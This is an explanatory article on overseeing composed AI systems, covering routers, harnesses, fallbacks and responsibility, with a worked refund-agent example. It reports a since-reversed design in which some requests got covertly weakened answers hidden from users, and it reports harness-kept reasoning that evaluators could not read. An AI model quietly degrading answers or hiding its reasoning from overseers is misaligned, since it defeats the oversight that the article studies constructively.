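# Human oversight of composed AI systems: dividing responsibility, placing human decisions and diagnosing failures

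## What a composed AI system is and what it means to oversee one

A composed AI system is a product in which models, software and people together produce the output. The model is the trained network that turns an input into text or a proposed action. The harness is the software around the model that supplies instructions, context, memory and tools and carries out the model's actions. Many products also have a router, which picks the model or person that handles each request. A customer who writes to a shop's support assistant uses all of these parts but sees only the reply.

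Researchers usually call the technical part of a composed AI system a "compound AI system". *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) defines this as a system that handles tasks with several interacting components, and *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) lists retrievers, agents, tools and orchestrators among the components. Neither definition includes people, but a definition written for oversight should, because a reviewer's approval can determine the system's output just as a model's answer can.

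Human oversight of such a system means people watch what it does and have the power to change it. This is harder than checking a single model, because an error someone notices in the output may have started in the router, the instructions, a tool or an earlier approval.

### One refund request from start to finish

A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent to handle 10,000 refund requests a month. A router chooses between a small model and a large one, and each case takes about five tool calls. A tool call is a model's request that the harness run a function, such as a database lookup. A wrong refund costs the retailer $200. Having an employee review a case takes ten minutes and costs $4. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

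A customer writes that a blender arrived cracked and wants the money back. The router gets the message first. A request that looks routine goes to the small model, anything else to the large one, so the router has settled how much capability the case gets before anyone has looked at the order. (Routers may also perform a fallback, a switch to another model when the first is unavailable or a check flags the request.)

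Next the harness builds the context from the refund rules, the customer's message and a description of each tool. The model has only this text and its training to work from. If the harness leaves out the rule that sale items are not refundable, and no tool returns it, even an excellent model will not apply it.

The model responds by proposing to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Three more lookups follow: the delivery record, the customer's earlier refunds and the warranty terms. On the fifth call, the model proposes sending $200 through the payment service. The model only produces text requesting the payment, and the harness then makes the payment, refuses it or holds it for a person.

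*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, formalizes this loop by defining a harness as a triple of procedures, *h* = (*C*, *U*, *T*). *C* selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model sees, *U* carries out the model's response and returns feedback, and *T* determines when the episode ends. The model *m* provides a probability distribution over responses to the context it receives. The paper defines the agent as the pair (*m*, *h*), so how good an agent a model makes can be judged only for a specified harness.

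Suppose the refund agent's harness holds payments for review. The reviewer sees the information that the screen's designers chose to include, and can approve or reject the payment. The customer then receives a message that the refund is on its way, but this message is weak evidence that the retailer paid it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that reports it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the refund, the outcome is whether the payment appears in the retailer's ledger.

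Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides the system slightly differently, into model, harness, tools and environment, and treats each as "a potential point of oversight". The environment is the product the agent runs in, along with the files, websites and systems the agent can reach. According to the post, good training does not stop attackers from exploiting a model if the harness is badly set up, a tool allows too much or the environment is exposed. For example, if the refund agent's payment tool had no upper limit, a better model would not remove that weakness.

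### The parties

Different people control different parts of this path. In the invented case, an outside software firm assembled the agent for the retailer.

| Party | In the refund case | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer: trains a model | The companies behind the small and the large model | What the model knows and how it tends to behave |
| System builder: assembles the harness and the router | The software firm | Instructions, tools, routing threshold, the reviewer's screen |
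| Deployer: puts the system to use | The retailer | Refund policy, payment limits, time and staff for review |
| Operator: runs or supervises the system from day to day | A customer-service manager | Whether the agent keeps running, and which cases go to people |
| Reviewer: checks a particular output, plan or action | A support employee | Whether one refund goes through |

One person or organisation can hold several of these roles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an oversight framework by researchers from computer science, psychology and law, gives the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and also overrides its mistakes. A retailer with its own engineers could be both system builder and deployer.

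Overseeing an AI agent while using it can be a burden. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the typical user has to pursue their own goal while also granting permissions, checking accuracy and foreseeing side effects. They want developers to build interfaces that keep the overseer aware of what is happening, and deployers to train and rotate staff. They think nearly all of this work currently falls on the user.

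### The same model in different harnesses

A model's score can depend heavily on its harness. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published on 3 September 2026, gives OpenAI's flagship model headline scores of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

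The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface. The model receives all the information it needs to solve a game, but has to select what to carry forward in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses context features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's reasoning state between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and applies compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can keep using earlier work.

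The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The Standard harness scored 62.7% at "max" effort, and the Provider Adapter scored 99.9% at "high". This does not explain the gap, which remains when both harnesses use the same setting. At max effort they scored 62.7% and 98.6%, and at high effort 54.8% and 99.9%. Across six effort levels, the Standard harness scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, while the Provider Adapter never scored below 96.7%, its result with reasoning effort set to "none". The Provider Adapter also cost less at max effort, $17,332 against $26,098.

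OpenAI had already described a likely mechanism when testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every game action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in this finding because it was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's later runs of Astra point the same way.

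ARC Prize reports both conditions because one shows how models compare under identical conditions and the other shows how well a model does with its provider's own features. Readers can easily confuse the two. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts how the press, including TNW, compared 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

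Games differ greatly from customer service, and evidence from more ordinary work is mixed. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark in *Finding the Right Fit*. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in the OpenHands harness and 30% in the PI harness. GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI, so the ranking of the two models reversed. Some causes of these differences are mundane. PI's command shell has no default time limit, and 34 runs hung on a final command that never returned. OpenHands ends a run after repeated identical failures, which stopped 48 runs in which another model, Kimi K3, kept sending an edit request without its required content.

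Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three coding harnesses and also reran the same model in the same harness, a control that most such comparisons lack. Changing the harness altered the outcome of about 13% of hard tasks, and so did a plain rerun. Where they had enough tasks to set a bound, most differences between harnesses were within 5 points. The exceptions were particular pairings of model and harness. The OpenCode harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

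This weakens part of the result from Li and colleagues. Claude led GPT in OpenHands by five tasks out of 63, and a rerun might well erase that lead. Claude's drop from 36 solved tasks to 19 is much harder to explain by chance. So changing the harness can have almost no effect or a large one, and you can't tell which from the model's name. The retailer has to test its own combination more than once, and test again after changing any part of it.

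The router adds to the problem. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) examines a question-answering system that retrieves passages and then routes the query to one of two models. The best number of passages to retrieve depended on the routing threshold, so tuning the two settings separately was not enough. If the retailer sends more cases to the small model to save money, the best amount of order history to include may change too.

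### Monitoring, intervening and the kinds of oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when necessary to mitigate risks. Oversight therefore requires both monitoring and the ability to intervene. A manager who sees wrong refunds on a dashboard but cannot stop them is not overseeing the system. A stop button is also of little use if nobody can tell when to press it.

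Their framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer consists of the task, the AI system, any people who do the work with it, and the organisation's rules for that work. In the refund case, these are the customer's request, the models with their router and harness, the support staff and the refund policy. The oversight layer has its own task (preventing harm from wrong decisions), technology (logs and alerts), personnel and organisation, including the hours the retailer sets aside for checking. An employee who approves payments as a routine step works in both layers, so somebody else needs to check the approvals.

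Oversight can mean approving each action, supervising a running system or setting its rules, and the costs differ enormously.

Approval is usually given through a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve one action before the system takes it. A prompt before every tool call would require the retailer's staff to make 50,000 decisions a month. A ten-minute review of every case would take about 1,670 hours and cost $40,000. Anthropic lets users of its products mark each kind of action as always allowed, subject to approval or blocked, and acknowledges that people sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. Its coding product also offers plan approval, in which the user edits and approves a plan before work starts and can still interrupt later.

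Under supervision, refunds instead go out unless the operator halts the agent or takes over a case. The operator needs far less time per refund, but has to notice problems in time to stop them.

Overseers can set rules for cases that nobody will review. The retailer might cap automatic refunds, withdraw a tool or change the routing threshold, and each decision would affect thousands of requests. The retailer would base such a decision on patterns across many cases, such as a rising share of wrong refunds from the small model. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as opposed to real-time oversight of single outputs, and add a compliance layer for enforcing legal and contractual duties. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition, which includes adjusting a system's parameters but excludes monitoring its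 performance and making engineering decisions. The wider definition is more useful for a composed system, since a badly set router may be noticeable only in the monthly figures.

### What makes an overseer effective

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions are met. All four can fail in the refund case.

The first is causal power, meaning that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A reviewer's "reject" button that works only after the payment has gone through is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

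Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not everything, about the situation, the risk and the available remedies. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary ("item arrived damaged, refund due") cannot tell whether the delivery record supports it. In the ARC-AGI-3 comparison, everything the model carried forward in the Standard harness was in notes that people could read. The harness that scored far better also preserved reasoning that the evaluators could not see. System builders may face the same choice between better performance and a record that people can read.

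Self-control means that the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive. At ten minutes a case, a reviewer working an eight-hour shift without breaks would check 48 refunds, most of them presumably fine. Even a competent and willing reviewer can lose focus when the work is dull or they are exhausted.

The fourth condition is fitting intentions, which means the person wants to mitigate the risks with due regard for everyone else's interests. If the retailer pays reviewers per case closed, they have a reason to approve quickly. Having to justify decisions may make people more careful, but if only rejections require a written report, some reviewers will approve doubtful refunds.

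On this account, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility. A reviewer who had no access to the delivery record would therefore not be morally responsible for missing the contradiction, even if they had signed the approval. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading their definition as a legal one. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and they don't specify how much is enough because that depends on the setting.

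The second condition is the hardest to meet in composed systems. The relevant signs may be spread across a router's log, a model provider's servers and a payment ledger. Gaube and colleagues expect that real-time oversight may sometimes be infeasible for systems with several models or agents. They suggest that such systems might also need guardrails that people put in place before deployment. For the refund agent, one guardrail could be a limit inside the payment tool, which holds even when the reviewer misses the error.

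## Setting and supervising the routing between models

A router must estimate how hard or risky a request is, usually before any model has worked on it. Four common designs are fixed rules, a learned classifier, a cascade, and a safety check with a fallback. They differ in who sets the threshold and who can later find out which model handled the request.

### How routers decide

Fixed rules are the simplest way to route claims between models. The software firm that built the refund agent might send claims under $50 to the small model and all others to the large one. The retailer can ask for a different cut-off, and anyone with access to the configuration can read the rule. But rules only cover the kinds of difficulty that somebody thought of, so a $30 claim with a contradictory delivery record would still go to the small model.

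A learned classifier is a small model trained on past examples to estimate how likely a request is to be hard. The router compares this estimate with a threshold to pick a model. The system builder sets the threshold, or the model developer does if the router is part of its product. A log can record the score for each request, but a score of 0.4 doesn't show how the classifier arrived at it, and customers can't see which model was chosen unless the product displays it.

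In a cascade, the small model tries every case first. A check then accepts its answer or passes the case to the large model. The check might use the small model's stated confidence, a grade from another model, or a comparison of the proposed refund with the order. The system builder sets the pass mark, and people with access to the logs can see both answers if the harness keeps the rejected one. The check judges an actual answer, which is an advantage over guessing from the request which model to use. But hard cases require paying for both models, and a confident wrong answer may never reach the large one. The harness also has to hold any payment until the check finishes, because otherwise a mistaken $200 refund could go out first.

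A safety check looks for dangerous content, regardless of how difficult the request is. In the Claude models discussed below, Anthropic sets the threshold. Companies that build on those models cannot change it and see only what Anthropic reports about each decision.

These designs can be combined. The refund agent's own classifier might choose the large model, and that model's developer might then route the case to a third model for safety reasons. Two companies would then have set the thresholds that determined which model answered.

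### What misrouting costs

Suppose that 80% of the 10,000 monthly refund requests are easy and the small model handles them with 97% accuracy. The large model handles the remaining 20% with 95% accuracy. The expected errors are:

- easy cases: 8,000 × 3% = 240
- hard cases: 2,000 × 5% = 100
- total: 340

Now suppose the router fails and sends everything to the small model, which gets only 70% of hard cases right. The hard cases then produce 2,000 × 30% = 600 errors, and the total rises to 840, even though neither model has changed. If every error is a wrong refund, the monthly loss rises from $68,000 to $168,000.

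The broken router would send the small model cases it was never meant to handle, so the model's overall accuracy would fall from 97% to 91.6%. A manager who looks only at accuracy by model would probably blame the small model. Retraining it or rewriting its instructions would be a poor response, because the fault is in the router.

Short failures are harder to find. Each misrouted hard case adds 0.25 expected errors, and the agent gets about 67 hard cases a day, so one bad day adds about 17 errors. The monthly total varies by about 18 (one standard deviation) through chance alone, even when the router works. The month's error count would therefore tell the manager almost nothing. The small model's share of traffic, however, would jump from 80% to 100% on the day itself. The operator should watch that share, along with accuracy on a sample of cases that people have labelled easy or hard. (Requests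 can also go astray among servers that run the same model, as some of Anthropic's did in 2025.)

### GPT-5's broken switcher

GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, is a public example of routing between models. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes it as a network of weaker, cheaper models and stronger, more expensive ones, though many users took it for a single model. In ChatGPT, a router chose among the models and switched to deeper reasoning for requests it classified as needing it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess".

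On 8 August, Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had broken the day before and was down for "a chunk of the day", so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" (update reproduced in Willison, 2025). He promised to make it clearer which model was answering and easier for users to request reasoning themselves. Plus subscribers would also be able to keep using the older GPT-4o.

Altman also announced changes to the router's "decision boundary", the line that determines which model gets a request. OpenAI was therefore both repairing a failure and adjusting a threshold. People outside the company could not tell whether a bad answer came from the routing or from a weak model. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* reports that users posted simple maths and geography mistakes made by the new model and mocked it.

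The switcher probably doesn't account for all of those mistakes. Axios also noted that the non-reasoning model seemed much less of an advance than the reasoning one, and OpenAI gave no error counts for the hours the failure lasted. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routing, told Goldman that he suspected another cause but could not confirm it. The router may sometimes have sent parts of one query to different models, whose answers then contradicted each other. If he was right, even a label naming one model would have been incomplete.

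### The safety fallbacks in Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but with extra classifiers for high-risk subjects. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, released later, have a similar arrangement. Two Anthropic help pages, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, list the subjects and the substitute models.

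| Subject of the flagged request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both beneficial and harmful uses | Opus 5 | No fallback | Opus 5 |
| Development of frontier language models (a narrow set of tasks) | An Opus model | No fallback | Opus 5 |
| Extraction of the model's internal reasoning | An Opus model in the apps, no recommended substitute on the API | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

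The classifiers review everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and material from connected services. A user can therefore trigger a fallback with content they never typed. For example, if the refund agent used Fable 5 as its large model, a customer returning a security camera might attach a log showing how somebody broke into it. The log could set off the cybersecurity check even though the customer only wants a refund.

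*Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a post by Hyrax, which sells code review, relays a report from a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling. He said the check fired on a message containing only "hello" in six consecutive sessions, and he blamed the names of the disease-data tools connected to his session. This is one user's diagnosis, reported second-hand, but it is consistent with what Anthropic says the classifiers read.

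In Anthropic's apps, automatic switching is on by default. When the model changes, the app notifies the user and labels the response with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the less capable model until the user switches back. If users turn automatic switching off, the safety check still runs, but a flagged request pauses the conversation and they can send it to another model themselves.

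The API, through which other companies' software calls the models, has the opposite default. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API answers a flagged request with a refusal and a category such as "cyber" or "bio", although the category can be empty. The response carries HTTP status 200, the code for success, so a harness that checks only for error codes will miss the refusal, and a customer seeking a refund might get an empty reply.

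System builders have to request a fallback. They can accept the substitute that Anthropic recommends for each category or choose up to three models themselves. The response includes the name of the model that answered, and a usage record lists each attempt. Only a safety refusal triggers the fallback, so builders have to handle overloads and server errors from the first model separately.

After one fallback, the API may send later turns of the conversation directly to the substitute model for about an hour. Those turns have no marker of a switch, because no model declined them, but the usage record still identifies them.

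### What Anthropic hid at Fable 5's launch

Reports from June differ on what users could see. Hyrax claimed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, silently replaced Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 when a request touched on cybersecurity or biology. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users when their...* that requests about advanced AI development would silently "default to a less capable model". An earlier Fortune article (2026) instead described Fable 5 itself giving a deliberately weakened answer.

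The original system card supports that earlier article. In the passage that Willison (2026) quoted the day after the launch, Anthropic stated that the safeguards on frontier AI development "will not be visible to the user". Instead of falling back to a different model, Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness by altering the prompt or the model's internal workings. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic contrasted these safeguards with those for cybersecurity, biology and attempts to copy the model, which it treated as visible.

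Anthropic used two mechanisms. It disclosed the fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology from the start, but announced in the system card that it would hide the interventions on AI development from the people they affected. Hyrax's account of silent substitution contradicts Anthropic's description, though a stated design does not prove that every screen displayed the notice on the first day. According to the revised card, the web, desktop and mobile apps notify the user, while in "some Claude interfaces" the software emits an event, which is useful to a person only if somebody has built a display for it. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a developer guide from launch day, adds that some streamed responses began directly with the substitute's text and no switch event. The usage record still included the substitute's name.

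Anthropic reversed the hidden part within two days. In a post from its developer account that Willison (2026) reproduced, it explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them. It had used hidden safeguards because they could be narrowly targeted and shipped quickly with few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API customers would get a reason for the refusal.

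The hidden version was harder to oversee. A company that logged the serving model would have correctly recorded Fable 5 and no fallback, since none had happened, but would not have known that Anthropic had weakened the answer. The low estimate of affected traffic, 0.03%, doesn't help a company that cannot tell whether its own requests were affected.

### Weighing the fallback

A visible fallback has advantages over a refusal. A user with a harmless question still gets an answer, from what was until recently Anthropic's best generally available model. Anthropic's safety argument is that Fable 5 could significantly help somebody develop a biological weapon. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

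Some evidence suggests that the mechanism works. In the system card's cybersecurity evaluations, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, as expected if the classifiers catch the relevant requests. However, Anthropic ran most of these evaluations itself and has not published how much misuse the fallbacks prevented.

False positives were common in biology. Anthropic's August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing, and the company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. If that's right, most of the earlier biology fallbacks were on requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. Even after the update, Anthropic does not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

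How often a fallback happens depends heavily on the work. Fortune (2026) reported early data from Anthropic in which at least 95% of Fable sessions ran entirely on Fable. But *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, reports that safety classifiers triggered 42% of the time on the FrontierBench benchmark before Opus 5 and 5% with it. A company that does security work should expect a rate well above average. The retailer should expect a low rate, but even 5% of its 2,000 hard cases would mean 100 fallbacks a month.

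The rate can also change even if the customer changes nothing. Fable 5 returned in July, after nearly a month's absence, with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, and 9to5Google reported that routine coding and debugging might now trigger a switch to Opus 4.8. In August, Anthropic loosened the biology check. A company that tested its system in June and again in September could have got different mixtures of models under the same name.

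This makes it harder to know which model produced a result. Bricken and colleagues warn that analytics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs. They add that when one agent in a group gets a refusal, only that agent moves to the substitute, so two models can contribute to one result. Evaluators have the same problem. Inspect, the testing tool described on the UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* page, records which model served each generation.

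The switch may also reduce quality. When Fable 5.1 hands a conversation to an Opus model, the API drops Fable's private reasoning because the Opus models cannot read it. Discarding reasoning lowered scores sharply in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Nobody has shown an effect of that size in customer service, but a retailer that tests Opus only on conversations it handles from the start would miss any effect of the switch.

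A visible fallback seems a reasonable default for a general assistant, because most people would rather have a somewhat weaker answer than none. The case for it is weaker for an agent that spends money or produces evidence for an audit, where a delay may do less harm than an answer from a model that nobody has tested on the task.

### What a person should decide

The threshold comes first, and it should be based on costs. With the invented accuracies, sending a hard case to the small model adds a 25% chance of a $200 error, or $50 in expected losses. Suppose the large model costs 50 cents more per case and is at least as accurate on easy ones. If *p* is the probability that a case is hard, the large model is worth using when *p* × $50 > $0.50, or when *p* is above 1%. A threshold of 50% would be far too high here, though it might sound neutral. The software firm knows the price of each model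 and the retailer knows what a wrong refund costs, so they should set the threshold together and record who may change it.

Someone also has to approve the permitted substitutes for each reason a switch might happen. Anthropic's recommended routing saves the builder from maintaining a list, but Anthropic can change that routing. Naming the models lets the builder restrict fallbacks to ones it has tested. For the refund agent, the small model's 70% accuracy should rule it out as a substitute on hard cases, even when the large model is down. The builder has to apply the fallback setting throughout the system, because Anthropic's API takes it separately on every request. Bricken and colleagues list retry buttons and subagents among the places where developers forget to include it.

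Anthropic's documentation tells builders to discard any unfinished tool request if a safety check interrupts a model partway through a response. In the refund agent, that request could be a payment. The harness should let the substitute model propose the payment again, then check the ledger before sending money.

Whether someone needs to know about a switch depends on what they rely on. Someone who chose Fable 5 by name for research should see a notice of the substitution beside the answer. A customer seeking a refund probably cares little which model read the delivery record, but the reviewer who approves the payment and the manager who compares error rates should both know. For each case, the log should record the model requested, the model that answered, the reason for any switch and the threshold in force at the time.

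Finally, the retailer needs a rule for cases that no permitted model should handle. These include hard cases during an outage of the large model, requests that every permitted substitute has declined, and claims where a safety check fired on an attachment. The employee who gets such a case should be told why they received it, since "flagged for cybersecurity" may otherwise look like an accusation against the customer. Whether human review is worthwhile depends on how many errors reviewers catch. A one-day outage would produce about 67 hard cases. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about eleven hours, which the retailer would have to staff or let customers wait.

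## Deciding who is responsible for what

Suppose the refund agent pays $200 to a customer who changed their mind about a blender from a clearance sale. The retailer stopped refunding sale items in the spring and emailed the new policy to the software firm, but nobody there added it to the agent's instructions. The model proposed a refund, a support employee read the summary, "unwanted item, refund due", and approved it, and the harness sent the money. "Who was responsible?" could have four different answers, because "responsible" has at least four meanings.

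### Four senses of responsibility

Causal responsibility means having helped bring about the outcome. The missing instruction, the model's proposal and the employee's approval all qualify, since the retailer would have kept its $200 if any one had been different. Software can be a cause too, so the list can get long.

A duty to prevent the outcome exists before anything goes wrong. The retailer could have asked its policy manager to check that the agent followed each new rule, or the contract could have assigned that check to the software firm. Neither had happened, so nobody had this duty. This sense of responsibility is the most useful for someone setting up oversight, because organisations can assign duties in advance.

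Blame depends on what a person knew and could do, as in Sterz and colleagues' account. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) likewise requires that the person knew the facts, decided freely and had suitable alternatives. Blaming the support employee would be unfair because they never saw that the item was on sale. It is more reasonable to blame an engineer who read the email and ignored it.

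Somebody also has to answer for the outcome and repair it, by explaining what happened, correcting the records and bearing the loss. This can fall to people who did nothing wrong. Matthias describes a technician who steers a Mars vehicle from Earth, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, so society bears the cost collectively. (Who has to pay under the law is a separate matter.)

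People arguing about AI failures often shift from one sense of "responsible" to another. "The employee approved it" is a causal claim, and it doesn't establish that the employee had a duty to check for a sale or deserves blame for missing it.

### A table of decisions

Assigning duties starts with one output and a list of every decision that would have changed it if made differently. For each decision, the list records who makes it, who has the information to judge it and who can reverse it. Each entry names a post rather than a company, because someone who needs a payment stopped at midnight can't use an entry that says only "the software firm". A duty is misplaced when the three entries refer to different people.

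For the refund agent, the table might look like this before anybody has tried to fix it.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who can judge it | Who can reverse it | Same person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Firm's lead engineer | Lead engineer, by rerunning test cases | Lead engineer, until the developer withdraws the old version | Yes, for now |
| Instructions, including refund rules | Lead engineer | Retailer's policy manager | Lead engineer | No |
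| Retained context, such as order history | Lead engineer | Customer-service manager, who hears the complaints | Lead engineer | No |
| Tools the agent can call | Lead engineer | Lead engineer | Lead engineer | Yes |
| Permissions: largest payment without review | Retailer's finance manager | Finance manager | Lead engineer, who controls the payment tool | No |
| Routing threshold | Lead engineer | Lead engineer for model prices, finance manager for the cost of errors | Lead engineer | No |
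| Release of a held payment | Support employee | Staff who can open the order record | Nobody, once the money has gone | No |

Five of the seven rows have a mismatch, and the second explains what happened with the blender. The policy manager knew the rule but couldn't edit the instructions. The engineer who could edit them didn't know the rule, or hadn't read the email. If 2% of the 10,000 monthly requests concern sale items and the agent pays them all, the retailer loses $40,000 a month. The engineer could prevent this by adding one sentence to the instructions, whereas reviewers would have to catch 200 separate payments.

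Each row needs a different repair. The policy manager could maintain the refund rules in a file that the harness loads, or approve each new version of the instructions. The finance manager needs a setting that changes the payment limit without a call to the firm. For held payments, the firm should put the order record on the reviewer's screen, and the retailer could delay each transfer by an hour so that an employee can cancel a mistaken approval.

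Some mismatches are deliberate. Companies often require a second person to approve a large payment so that no one employee both makes and confirms the decision. This split is fine if the second person can see enough to disagree. A row in which one person does everything can still be a problem if that person has too much to do. The lead engineer makes five of these seven decisions and may have a dozen other clients.

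### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts her example, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Programmers, executives and others had all helped develop it, and their number obscured the responsibility of key individuals.

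The table helps with this problem because the people exist and each controlled something. Matthias makes the more radical claim that for some actions of a machine, nobody could fairly be blamed.

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. A manufacturer explains in the operating manual what a device will do, and so transfers control and responsibility to the operator. You are responsible if you burn down your house with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user expects that. A machine that keeps learning after delivery fits neither case. Matthias imagines an adaptive elevator that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and loses a lot of money for his company. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own parameters to suit the building's traffic, and the people who run the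 building didn't choose it either. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible, and he calls such cases the responsibility gap.

Other philosophers dispute this. The book chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Some philosophers think AI makes too many people responsible for a harm, which is close to Thompson's problem.

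The gap looks narrow for the refund agent. Its models don't learn from the refunds they handle, although their behaviour can still change when somebody alters the context or a developer adjusts a safety check. The retailer also knows from its tests to expect about 340 errors a month. Whoever chose to release the agent with that error rate can be asked to justify the choice. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge in a footnote, because knowing that "97% of elevators" operate near their best is no guarantee against errors. He is right about any single refund, which may be wrong in a way nobody could have foreseen. But the retailer can still assign the duty to find and correct wrong refunds, even when no one deserves blame for the original mistake.

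### The moral crumple zone

People often blame someone for a failure before working out who controlled what. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator of an automated system who takes the blame despite having limited control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, and they got it wrong. Plant managers had known about problems with a clogged pipe for weeks but kept the reactor running. Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human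 error.

The pattern returned in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the Volvo's own automatic braking was disabled in self-driving mode. The driver may have been watching a video, so some blame may well have been fair, but she had no say in whether the automatic braking was on.

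The technicians who operated the Therac-25 largely escaped this. They couldn't tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the press covered the accidents. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mostly right after a publicised accident. She also points to the position of the operators at Three Mile Island, who could see that something was wrong but lacked the information and authority to correct it.

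The support employee in the blender case is badly placed on both counts, because their name is on the approval, which a manager will find first, and the missing instruction is in another company's files. It would be sensible for the retailer to read both records before naming anyone responsible. Elish's evidence is a handful of accidents and mostly American press coverage, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

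### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions that would prevent a responsibility gap. It is mainly about autonomous weapons, but also applies the conditions to self-driving cars. Like Sterz and colleagues, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't think having a person "in the loop" is enough.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. This means the system's behavior would have changed in the right way if the facts or reasons had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but actually detected snow in the background. It did well on its pictures but would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

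A refund agent would have the same flaw if, for instance, it approved most requests in which the customer sounds upset. The retailer can test for tracking by submitting the same request twice and changing only whether the item was on sale. If the agent approves both, it isn't tracking the policy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open how reliable the agent has to be, because they think a reasonable threshold depends on the purpose. They also accept that a system can be under full human control and still do wrong. For example, a retailer that wanted to refuse valid claims could build an agent that tracked this wish perfectly.

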